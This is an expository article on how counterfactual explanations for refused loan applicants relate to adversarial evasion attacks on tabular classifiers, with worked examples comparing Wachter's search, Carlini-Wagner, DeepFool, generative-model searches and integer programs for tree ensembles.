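# Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations in decisions made from tabular data

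## Background: advice for refused applicants and attacks on the same model

A counterfactual explanation explains a model's decision by showing a person a changed version of their record that the model would have decided differently. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. A lender that relies on a statistical model has reason to care about both, because honest applicants who were refused want to know what would have to be different next time, and dishonest applicants want to know what to enter on the form to get approved. Answering either question means searching for a small change to the record that moves the output from refusal to approval, but research on counterfactual explanations began in the philosophy of language and research on adversarial examples in spam filtering.

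### From a table row to a decision

Tabular data are records with named features, such as income or number of credit accounts, with one row per person. A typical model turns a row x into a decision in two steps. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) writes this as h(x) = g(f(x)), where f computes a single number, the score, from the features, and g compares the score with a threshold and returns the decision. The decision boundary is the set of cases whose score equals the threshold.

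In the simplest models the score is a weighted sum of the features. Take an invented lender with two features and the rule

f = 2·income + accounts − 5,

who approves every applicant with f ≥ 0. Both features are in rescaled units, so one unit of accounts need not be one account, and fractions make sense. An applicant with income 1 and accounts 1, written (1, 1), has a score of 2 + 1 − 5 = −2, and the lender refuses the loan.

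The applicant is 2 points short. Each unit of income adds 2 points and each unit of accounts adds 1. Raising income alone by 1 gives the record (2, 1) and a score of 4 + 1 − 5 = 0, which is just enough. Raising accounts alone by 2 gives (1, 3), which also scores 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. Any combination of changes works if twice the rise in income plus the rise in accounts is at least 2.

### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

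A counterfactual conditional has the form "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case", where S did not in fact happen. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker (in 1968) and David Lewis (in 1973) proposed that such a sentence is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Its truth therefore depends on what makes one world closer than another. Freiesleben (2020) recounts in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that Lewis admitted this was the theory's weak spot. Machine learning adopted the idea and has the same problem, in the form of choosing a distance measure.

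*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) applied the idea to automated decisions. In its example, a person with an annual income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. In general, the explanation states that the score was p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have been p′ if those variables had had other values and all else had stayed constant. Ideally, it changes the values as little as possible. For the applicant at (1, 1), one such explanation is "With an income of 2 you would have been approved."

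A counterfactual explanation describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues liken it to a statement about someone's beliefs, of the form "if q were false, S would not believe p". Such a statement can be correct even when the reason for the belief is silly, as in their example of S trusting a person for being a Capricorn. This is convenient for a lender, who can issue the explanation without knowing what causes people to repay, but it also means the explanation can be accurate when the rule it describes is a bad one.

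Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or obtain a better one later. Recourse concerns the last of these aims. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define it as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model, and they count only changes to features that the person can alter. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, distinguish between asking what profile would have led to the loan and asking what actions would have led to that profile. The first question can be answered from the model alone, but the second also requires causal knowledge of the applicant's circumstances, since acting on one feature can shift others. Most of the 50-odd methods in the survey address only the first question. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) keeps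 the same distinction, but many papers, including that of Pawelczyk and colleagues, use "recourse" and "counterfactual explanation" interchangeably.

Advice meant to be followed should also be actionable and plausible. It is actionable if it changes only features the person can alter. Karimi and colleagues distinguish features a person can act on directly (a bank balance), features that change only as a consequence of something else (a credit score) and features that never change (a birthplace). Advice is plausible if the changed record resembles records that occur in the data. A record can have one property without the other. Karimi and colleagues imagine that the United States refuses a visa to a doctoral student from the Middle East. Students with much the same record but another birthplace may well get visas, so the changed record is plausible, but the student cannot change their birthplace.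 Conversely, a person may take feasible steps and end up with a combination of values so rare that the model has little basis for a confident decision.

Sometimes a refused applicant has no recourse. Ustun and colleagues show that a linear rule gives everyone recourse if all its features are actionable and it does not give everyone the same decision. The invented loan rule meets these conditions if applicants can raise their income or their accounts, but real models may not. Ustun and colleagues trained a series of models on data from 30,000 credit card customers, strengthening a penalty that leaves fewer features in the model. Test error hardly changed, but some people lost all recourse, and the change required of the median person who still had it nearly doubled. People lost recourse because of a feature recording whether they had *ever* defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. A feature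 recording recent defaults would have left them some recourse.

### Adversarial examples and evasion attacks

Research on attacks began with e-mail. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up one term per feature of the message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. Each feature the spammer changes has a cost, because a heavily disguised advertisement sells less. The spammer therefore looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the sum down far enough for the message to pass. Dalvi and colleagues called the result the "minimum cost camouflage", and their spammer uses it only when it costs less than getting the message through is worth.

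That spammer knows the filter perfectly, but real spammers do not. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) assumed that the attacker could only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. They defined the cost of an evasion as a weighted sum of the changes to the features. They showed that for a linear rule with continuous features, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost. If the features in the loan rule have equal costs, that feature is income, which has a weight of 2, compared with 1 for accounts.

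Lowd and Meek also tried the attack on two filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could add or remove words from a list of 23,000 English words, and needed a median of 23 changes to get past a naive Bayes filter and 10 to get past a maximum entropy filter. More than half the time, the attacker used at most 17% more changes than the true minimum. These figures slightly overstate the attacker's success because they leave out the runs (16% for one filter, 28% for the other) in which the attacker never found a feature that changed the filter's decision.

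The term "adversarial example" comes from work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make a neural network assign it a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every picture they tried, on all the networks they studied, and the changes were hard to see. A network labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective. Noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large left none correctly classified.

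*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs altered by small but intentionally worst-case changes, and attributes neural networks' vulnerability to them mainly to the networks' linear behaviour. Other researchers have disputed that explanation. Whatever the cause, using a simple model does not prevent the problem, since Szegedy and colleagues also fooled plain linear classifiers.

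In an evasion attack, someone submits an adversarial example to a model already in use. (Corrupting the training data instead is called poisoning.) Freiesleben gives a lending example in which an applicant claims two more pets than she has because pets happen to raise the score and the bank is unlikely to check. Under the loan rule, the applicant at (1, 1) could write an income of 2 on the form without earning it, which is an evasion attack, or find better-paid work and then write 2, which is recourse. Both produce the record (2, 1) and a score of 0, so the lender cannot tell them apart from the row alone.

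Wachter and colleagues had already remarked that, under the right distance measure, the smallest perturbation with which an attacker can change the label is a counterfactual. Freiesleben objects to equating adversarial examples with counterfactual explanations because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified.

### Distance as a stand-in for cost

What a change really costs a person is hard to observe, so most methods substitute a distance between the old record and the new one. Researchers call this distance the recourse cost when they are giving advice and the size of the perturbation when they are studying attacks. Write δ₁ for the change in income and δ₂ for the change in accounts. Three measures, called norms, are in common use:

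- ℓ1 is the sum of the changes, |δ₁| + |δ₂|.
- ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, whichever of |δ₁| and |δ₂| is greater.

All three norms extend to any number of features. Some authors also use ℓ0, the number of features that change. The table shows all three norms for three changes, each of which moves the applicant at (1, 1) exactly to the boundary.

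| Change | New record | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income +1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accounts +2 | (1, 3) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both +2/3 | (5/3, 5/3) | 1.33 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Raising income alone is the smallest of the three changes under ℓ1, but raising both features a little is smaller under ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The applicant and the rule are the same in each case, so the difference comes only from the distance measure. Wachter and colleagues prefer ℓ1 for explanations because it tends to concentrate the change in a few features, and short advice is easier to understand. They observed that most attacks of the time spread small changes over many variables.

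The choice of units matters as much as the choice of norm. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, then searched for the smallest change to a student's data that would make the predicted result average. One strong student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. Using squared ℓ2 distance on the raw numbers, with race restricted to its two recorded values, the search returned a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grades span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in grades counted as a short distance. When the researchers divided each squared change by the feature's spread, the search returned 3.5 and 33.1. As a first choice, they recommend an ℓ1 sum in which each change is divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical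 gap between a person's value and the median. The loan rule's rescaled units take the place of such a correction.

Ustun and colleagues measure changes in percentiles of the population instead. Their "maximum percentile shift" is the largest move that any feature makes, so it resembles the ℓ∞ norm. A value of 0.25 means that some feature must move by at least 25 percentiles. To draw up advice, they use another formula, which penalizes a rise from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income more than a rise from the 50th to the 55th.

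No distance formula of this kind quite captures how much effort a change takes. Distance is usually the same in both directions, but as Karimi and colleagues point out, spending $500 is easier than saving it. A short distance is decent evidence that two records are similar, but weaker evidence that a person can get from one to the other.

### The public data sets

Most experiments on these questions use a handful of public tables.

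- Adult holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica released, covers offenders from Broward County, Florida, as *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021) notes. The usual task, in the wording of *DiCE-Extended* (2025), is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years.
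- German Credit describes 1,000 people who took credit from a bank and labels each a good or bad risk. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) describes both this table and the next.
- HELOC, from the credit-scoring company FICO, contains anonymised applications by US homeowners for a home equity line of credit. The label records whether the applicant has ever been more than 90 days late with a payment.
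- Give Me Some Credit comes from a 2011 competition on the data-science site Kaggle, as *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (2022) reports. The version that Ustun and colleagues used has 150,000 people, and the task is to predict financial distress within two years.
- Default of Credit Card Clients covers 30,000 customers in Taiwan in 2005, and the task is to predict whether they default on a payment. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) page lists 23 features.

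These datasets are benchmarks, not live lending systems. Adult and COMPAS do not concern loans, though *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) describes them, along with German Credit, as standard in the field. Researchers train their own models on the data and decide which features a person may change. *When Bits Break Recourse*, for example, lets people in Adult change their education and working hours but not their age, sex or race. Because nobody in the datasets receives the advice, a study can count how often a recommended change flips the model's decision, but not how many people would have managed to make that change.

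Papers sometimes use different versions of the same data set. HELOC has 10,459 rows and 40 features in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, but 9,871 rows and 23 features in *GLOBE-CE* (2023), so recourse costs from two papers may not be comparable even when both name the same data set.

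## Finding the smallest change that flips a decision

The lender and the attacker can both pose the problem of finding the record x′ closest to the applicant's record x, subject to f(x′) ≥ 0. For a neural network, this constraint is hard to handle directly because the score can change in complicated ways from one record to another. Researchers therefore replace the constraint with something an optimiser can handle, and their methods differ mainly in the replacement they use. A linear score needs no replacement, so it is a good case for checking whether the methods agree.

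Write a linear score as f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weights, b is a constant and w·x is the weighted sum of the features. The loan rule has w = (2, 1) and b = −5. The applicant at (1, 1) scores −2, so the missing score, written m, is 2. Under the ℓ2 distance, the shortest way to a straight boundary runs at right angles to it, and w points in exactly that direction. A move of t·w raises the score by t times ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 + 1 = 5. The applicant needs 2 points, so t = 2/5 = 0.4 and the change is

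0.4·(2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4).

The new record is (1.8, 1.4), which scores 3.6 + 1.4 − 5 = 0. The change has length √(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.894, slightly less than the 0.94 for raising both features by 2/3. For any linear score, the smallest ℓ2 change is m·w/‖w‖², and any method that minimises ℓ2 distance should return it, whether the user wants an adversarial example or a counterfactual explanation.

### A penalty for missing the target score

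Wachter and colleagues look for the record x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − s)² + d(x, x′),

where s is the target score and λ is a positive weight. One term grows as the score misses the target and the other grows as the record moves. They solve for x′, raise λ, solve again, and stop when the score is close enough to s. Any optimiser that can train the model will do for the search. Because an optimiser can get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best, they start it from several random records and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

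Pawelczyk and colleagues put λ on the distance instead, and minimise (f(x′) − s)² + λ·d(x, x′). The trade-off is the same, but λ now has to shrink during the search. (Their text still describes λ as increasing, which fits only the original version.) Their form is convenient for algebra, so take it with squared ℓ2 distance and s = 0. For a linear score and a change δ, the quantity to minimise is

(w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖².

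At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives (w·δ − m)·w + λδ = 0. So δ has to be a multiple of w. Substituting δ = t·w leaves t‖w‖² − m + λt = 0, and therefore

δ = m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²).

The extra λ in the denominator makes the change too short. For the applicant at (1, 1), the formula gives these results:

| λ | Change | Length | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.40, 0.20) | 0.447 | −1 |
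| 1.25 | (0.64, 0.32) | 0.716 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | (0.784, 0.392) | 0.877 | −0.04 |
| 0.01 | (0.798, 0.399) | 0.893 | −0.004 |
| limit at 0 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.894 | 0 |

For every positive λ, the lender would still refuse the applicant. The squared penalty is nearly flat close to the target, so a very small shortfall in the score adds almost nothing to it, and a change that stops slightly short of the target always gives a lower total than one that reaches it. A lender who uses this search must therefore check the final record with the model before offering it as advice, or aim above the threshold. For example, with λ = 1 and a target of s = 0.4, the missing score becomes 2.4 and the change is 2.4/6·(2, 1), which is (0.8, 0.4) again.

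With the weighted ℓ1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, and a spread of 1 for both features, only income changes. The optimal increase is 1 − λ/8, which approaches 1 as λ approaches 0, so the advice is "raise income by 1". Lowd and Meek's smallest change that evades the classifier is the same.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

In image recognition, one of the standard attacks comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They minimise

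d(x, x′) + c·ℓ(x′), with every feature of x′ between 0 and 1.

Here c is a positive constant and ℓ is a loss that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. They tried seven such losses and found that the most effective one compares the network's raw scores for the competing classes. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that for a linear rule with two outcomes, this loss becomes max(0, −2f(x′)). It falls by 2 for each point the record's score rises, until the record reaches the boundary, and stays at zero after that.

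If we use squared ℓ2 distance again and ignore the limits of 0 and 1 for now, the gradient of the objective is 2δ − 2c·w while the lender still refuses x′, so the best change is δ = c·w. With c = 0.2, the change is (0.4, 0.2), which leaves the score at −1. With c = 0.4, it is (0.8, 0.4), which puts the applicant exactly on the boundary. Raising c further has no effect, because the loss is already zero and moving farther only adds distance. Pawelczyk and colleagues give c·w as the solution without restricting c, but it holds only up to c = m/‖w‖². At c = 1, it would move the applicant to (3, 2), with a score of 3, even though (1.8, 1.4) gives a lower value of the objective.

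The attack can reach the decision boundary with a finite weight on its loss, whereas the squared penalty in Wachter's search reaches it only as the weight goes to infinity. Wachter's search could use the attack's loss and still be a search for explanations.

The choice of c matters more with real networks. Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on handwritten digits with values of c from 0.01 to 100. It rarely worked when c was below 0.1, and although it always worked above 1, the changes were larger than necessary. With a large c, the optimiser reduces the loss first and the distance afterwards, whereas the smallest c that works makes it reduce both together. They therefore use a modified binary search to look for that smallest value. In 70% of cases, the resulting change was within 5% of the best they found for any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

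The limits of 0 and 1 keep every pixel value valid for an image. In a table, similar limits can restrict a feature to values that are believable or that the person could achieve. Suppose the applicant's income cannot exceed 1.5. Raising income to that limit adds 1 of the 2 missing points, and the other must come from accounts, so the nearest approved record is (1.5, 2), at a distance of 1.12.

Limits of this kind are not enough for features that take only a few values. In the law school data used by Wachter and colleagues, race is coded as 0 or 1, but an unrestricted search returned values such as 0.3 and −1. Limiting the range to between 0 and 1 would have ruled out −1 but not 0.3. They instead ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the closer result. This works for one two-valued feature, but the number of runs doubles with each one added.

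### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses no penalties, so there is no λ or c to choose. For a linear score, it computes the exact smallest change that reaches the decision boundary in a single step, as −f(x)·w/‖w‖². The applicant at (1, 1) has f = −2, so the change is 2/5·(2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4).

For any other score that has a gradient, the algorithm repeats that step:

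1. Replace the score with its tangent plane at the current record, treating the gradient as the weight vector.
2. Move to the nearest point at which the tangent plane is zero.
3. Stop if the decision has flipped. Otherwise start again from the new record.

The final change often puts the input exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the change by 1.02 to cross it. For the loan applicant, this gives a change of (0.816, 0.408) and a score of 0.04.

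DeepFool's steps are greedy, so their sum may not be the smallest change that flips the decision. Suppose the lender in the loan example squares income, so that f = income² + accounts − 5. The applicant at (1, 1) scores −3, and the gradient there is (2, 1). DeepFool moves the applicant by 3/5·(2, 1) = (1.2, 0.6) to (2.2, 1.6), which scores 1.44. The decision has flipped, so the algorithm stops after one step of length 1.34. But the lender would also approve (1.94, 1.24), which is only 0.97 away. An applicant who followed DeepFool's result as advice would make a change 38% larger than necessary.

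The results on image networks were much better than this example suggests. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the average change was 0.11 times the length of the image vector, compared with 0.12 for the method of Szegedy and colleagues and 0.39 for the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The latter shifts every pixel by the same amount in one step. Nobody had computed the true minimum, so it was unclear how close 0.11 was to it.

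DeepFool also works with other norms. Under ℓ∞, every feature changes by |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, in the direction that moves the score toward the decision boundary. For the loan rule, each feature changes by 2/3, which gives the record (5/3, 5/3). Under ℓ1, only income changes, which gives (2, 1).

### When the three answers are the same

Pawelczyk and colleagues proved theorems about these resemblances for scores that are linear, or close to linear around the applicant. As λ tends to 0, Wachter's search gives the same record as the Carlini-Wagner attack if c = m/‖w‖², and the same record as DeepFool if the target score is s = 0. In the loan example, all three then return (1.8, 1.4).

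In the 2021 preprint, Pawelczyk and colleagues had claimed something stronger, namely that the answers agree exactly at

λ* = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1).

This is wrong. The paper's first lemma correctly gives the change as m·(wwᵀ + λI)⁻¹w, where wwᵀ is the matrix of products of the weights and I is the identity matrix. The appendix then inverts this matrix with the Sherman-Morrison formula but drops the leading factor 1/λ, so it gets m·λ·w/(λ + ‖w‖²), which is λ times the correct change.

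For the loan rule, λ* = 5/4 = 1.25. The faulty formula gives a change of 2·1.25/6.25·(2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4), which puts the record exactly on the boundary. But the record that minimises the objective at λ = 1.25 is (1.64, 1.32), and its score is 3.28 + 1.32 − 5 = −0.4, so advice based on the published value of λ would fail.

Two simpler checks also reveal the error. When λ is close to 0, distance is barely penalized, so the search should go all the way to the target, but the faulty formula gives a change close to zero. And according to the preprint itself, λ* is negative when ‖w‖² is below 1, which would reward distance instead of penalizing it.

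The version in the 2022 conference proceedings has the right formula, m·w/(λ + ‖w‖²), and replaces λ* with the limit. Wachter's search and the attack are therefore equivalent only in the limit. At any λ that a lender could use, the search makes a slightly smaller change than the attack.

How short? For a linear score the gap between the records from Wachter's search and the Carlini-Wagner attack is exactly

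|m/(λ + ‖w‖²) − c|·‖w‖,

as long as c is no larger than m/‖w‖². With λ = 1 and c = 0.4 the loan rule gives |2/6 − 0.4|·√5 = 0.149. At λ = 0.01 the gap is 0.002. It also shrinks as the applicant gets closer to approval. Someone at (2, 0.5) is half a point short, and with λ = 1 and c = 0.1 the gap for that applicant is 0.037.

Pawelczyk and colleagues derive this expression in their appendix, but the theorem they put forward is an upper bound:

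‖(m/λ)·(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) − c·I‖·‖w‖.

The bound is correct but not very useful. It uses the norm of a whole matrix, so it accounts for movement perpendicular to w, though neither method moves in those directions. With λ = 1 and c = 0.4, the bound is 3.58, while the true gap is 0.149. As λ approaches zero, the true gap vanishes but the bound grows without limit, reaching 446 at λ = 0.01. A lender with a linear model would do better to use the exact expression.

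The bound for DeepFool has the same form, with −f(x)/‖w‖² in place of c. In the limit, the remaining gap is |s|/‖w‖, which is the distance a safety margin adds. For example, if the lender aims for a score of 0.5 so that applicants are comfortably approved, the advice becomes (1, 0.5), which points in the same direction as the minimal attack but goes 0.22 further.

### Searching among realistic records

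These objectives don't keep x′ close to records that occur in the data. One remedy is to train a generative model, which learns to produce realistic records from a short list of numbers called a code. An encoder turns a record into a code z, and a decoder G turns a code back into a record. The search then changes z, and G produces x′ from the changed code.

C-CHVAE, an explanation method from 2020, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns an encoder and decoder together. As Pawelczyk and colleagues describe it, the method looks for the smallest change to the applicant's code (the encoder's output) that makes the decoded record flip the decision, while holding protected features fixed. It samples codes at random within some radius of the applicant's code and widens the radius until one flips the decision. Natural adversarial examples, an attack that Zhao, Dua and Singh proposed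 in 2018, uses nearly the same search, but with a generative adversarial network and a separately trained encoder.

As a toy example with the loan rule, suppose that accounts always equal income in the lender's data. A code then needs only one number, z, and the decoder is G(z) = (z, z). The applicant has z = 1. A decoded record scores 3z − 5, which reaches zero at z = 5/3, so both searches aim to find the record (5/3, 5/3). The unrestricted minimum, (1.8, 1.4), is 0.894 from the applicant. The decoded record is slightly farther away, at 0.94, but it resembles other people's records and the unrestricted minimum does not.

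Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two objectives are identical if both methods use the same encoder and decoder and C-CHVAE has no protected features. The proof substitutes δ for the new code minus the old code, which turns one problem into the other. The assumption about protected features matters because a lender would want to hold features such as sex or birthplace fixed, while an attacker filling in a form might not.

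Two searches with identical objectives can still return different records if they sample randomly. Pawelczyk and colleagues bound the distance between these records by L·(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the radii at which the two searches succeeded and L is the most a decoded record can move per unit of movement in the code. In the toy version, L is √2 and both radii are 2/3, so the bound is 1.89, although two exact searches would return the same record. The bound uses only how far each output can be from the applicant's decoded record, so it doesn't show whether the two outputs lie on the same side of it.

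### Results on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared the methods on three public data sets: Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network on each. Accuracy was between 83% and 85% on Adult and COMPAS, and 71% to 72% on German Credit. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, then ran Wachter's search, C-CHVAE and the three attacks on test records to try to turn unfavourable decisions into favourable ones. All methods used the ℓ2 norm.

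The study's match rate is the share of people for whom an explanation and an attack produce nearly the same record. Two records match if the distance between them, divided by the square root of the number of features, is below a threshold of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. The division turns the distance into a typical difference per feature, so the middle threshold allows about 5% of a feature's range. Wachter's search matched DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack well, and C-CHVAE matched natural adversarial examples well. Some pairs that mixed a gradient method with a generative one had no matches.

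They also ranked the features by how much each method changed them, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The table gives the range of average correlations between explanations and attacks. "Same family" means that both methods follow gradients or both use a generative model.

| Data and model | Same family | Different families |
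|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.90–0.95 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92–0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88–0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93–1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92–0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.97–0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

In every row, whether the search uses a generative model matters more than whether its inventors meant it for advice or for attack. This is good evidence that the algorithms are closely related, even for neural networks, where the theorems apply only approximately.

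It is weaker evidence about advice and attacks in practice, because the set-up removed several of the usual differences between them. Most importantly, Pawelczyk and colleagues let every method change every feature, including age, race and sex. They did this to make the comparison fair, and they point out that a search can leave unchangeable features alone by following the gradient only for the others. But that restriction can change the answer. If the loan applicant cannot raise their income, the best advice is 2 more accounts, a distance of 2, while an attacker who can lie about both features still needs a distance of only 0.894.

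They also replaced Wachter's weighted ℓ1 distance with ℓ2, which changes the answer in the loan example from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4). For natural adversarial examples, they replaced the original attack's generative adversarial network with the encoder and decoder used by C-CHVAE. Because the two methods then share a generative model, the correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 between them are much less surprising.

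The rank correlation ignores the size of a change. The move (0.4, 0.2) ranks the features the same way as (0.8, 0.4) but leaves the applicant a full point short. The match rate partly makes up for this, but two records can be very close and still lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also report that no pair of records violated their bounds. This was guaranteed for logistic regression, where the bounds are proven. Violations were possible for the neural networks, but the bounds are so loose that the test was easy to pass.

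### Tree ensembles

Many models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests and boosted trees. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not include any, and the gradient methods would have failed on them. A tree's output is constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and DeepFool would divide by zero at its first step.

An integer program gets around this. It is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, usually 0 or 1, and the costs and constraints are linear. Suppose the lender replaces the loan rule with three small trees and approves anyone who gets at least two votes:

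- Tree A votes yes if income is at least 2.
- Tree B votes yes if accounts are at least 3.
- Tree C votes yes if income and accounts are both at least 1.5.

The applicant at (1, 1) gets no votes. Give each threshold a variable that is 1 if the new record reaches it and 0 otherwise. Call them p for income 1.5, q for income 2, r for accounts 1.5 and u for accounts 3. A record that reaches a higher threshold has also reached the lower one, so q ≤ p and u ≤ r. A further variable v stands for the vote of tree C, with v ≤ p and v ≤ r. The lender approves if q + u + v ≥ 2. Under ℓ1 the cost of the change is

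0.5p + 0.5q + 0.5r + 1.5u,

because each threshold costs the distance from the one before it.

There are three ways to get two votes. To get the votes of trees A and C, the record must move to (2, 1.5), a total change of 1.5. For trees B and C, it must move to (1.5, 3), a change of 2.5, and for trees A and B, it must move to (2, 3), a change of 3. The solver returns (2, 1.5), the smallest change. A real ensemble may have hundreds of trees and thousands of thresholds, and the number of combinations grows exponentially, but solvers can discard most of them without trying them.

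Cui and colleagues formulated the search for advice as an integer program in *Optimal Action Extraction for Random Forests and Boosted Trees* (2015), and Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph did the same for attacks in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016). If the costs and constraints are the same, the advice and the attack have exactly the same minimum cost by definition.

Integer programs also suit advice because restrictions are easy to add. If the applicant cannot change their accounts, the lender sets r = u = 0. Only tree A can then vote yes, so the program has no solution, which proves that raising income alone will never lead to approval. A gradient search that finds no solution does not prove this. The solution at cost 1.5 is still available to an attacker who can misreport accounts.

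### Reasons for a decision and ways to overturn it

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019), which often comes up in discussions of explanations and attacks, uses "explanation" in a different sense. The paper defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other features are. Such a set gives a sufficient reason for the decision, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives a way to change it. The paper defines a counterexample as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different decision.

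If each loan feature can take only two values, income 1 or 2 and accounts 1 or 3, the original rule refuses (1, 1) and approves (2, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 3). The only explanation for refusal is "income is 1 and accounts are 1", because neither value guarantees refusal without the other. The two counterexamples are "income is 2" and "accounts are 3", each of which guarantees approval on its own.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature, because a record that satisfied both would get two different decisions. It also means that a complete list of one kind is enough to work out the other. For example, the explanation for refusal is "income is 1 and accounts are 1". Changing either income to 2 or accounts to 3 contradicts it, and those are the two counterexamples. Contradicting both counterexamples requires income 1 and accounts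 1 together, which is the explanation. The same holds in their own example, a set of rules for deciding whether to wait for a restaurant table, which has two explanations for waiting and three counterexamples.

The paper defines an adversarial example as the closest record with a different decision. It is found by taking the counterexample nearest to the applicant and copying the remaining features from the applicant's record. "Income is 2" gives (2, 1), at a distance of 1, and "accounts are 3" gives (1, 3), at a distance of 2, so the adversarial example is (2, 1). Wachter's ℓ1 search gives the same advice in the limit. The duality therefore puts counterfactual explanations on the same side as attacks, and the reasons for the refusal on the other. A reader who has counterfactual explanations in mind might wrongly infer from the paper's title that the theorem shows advice and attacks to be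 opposites.

Listing every explanation takes a lot of computation, because a model can have exponentially many and each step of the algorithm by Ignatiev and colleagues involves problems for which no efficient general method is known. They tested it on neural networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, translating each network into an integer program. To keep the lists manageable, they made every pixel black or white and let only a small patch vary. With a 20-pixel patch on a picture of a 5, they found 20 explanations of one pixel each, so leaving any one of those pixels unchanged was enough to keep the answer at 5. The single counterexample therefore had to change all 20, and the network classified the changed picture as a 6.

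## Judging whether a changed record is an explanation or a model error

If a search returns (2, 1) for the refused applicant, the lender would approve that record, but approving it might be a mistake. If people with that record repay their loans, the record may be sound advice, but if they default, the search has found an error in the model. Researchers disagree about whether the definition of an explanation should include this distinction. Whichever definition an auditor adopts, someone still has to find out whether people with that record repay.

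### One object or two

Wachter and colleagues regarded adversarial examples as a kind of counterfactual, but they saw two practical differences. The attacks of the time spread the change over many features, and they produced images that could not really occur. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both points. Other researchers have fooled image networks by changing a single pixel, so changing only one feature does not turn an attack into an explanation. Attackers have also printed altered images, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the network, so such images can occur. Browne and Swift conclude that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent.

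*Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations* (Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon, 2024) points out that several groups have now found adversarial examples in tabular data. Tables had looked safer than images because nearly all the attacks known earlier were on images.

If counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same objects, they differ only in use. An explanation draws attention to the change, while an attack hides it. Freiesleben thinks this difference describes how the record is presented, not the record itself, because people's aims vary. Someone may ask for an explanation to cheat, and an attacker may want a realistic record because it is harder to detect. A lender would also want a different criterion because nobody can tell an applicant's intentions from a form.

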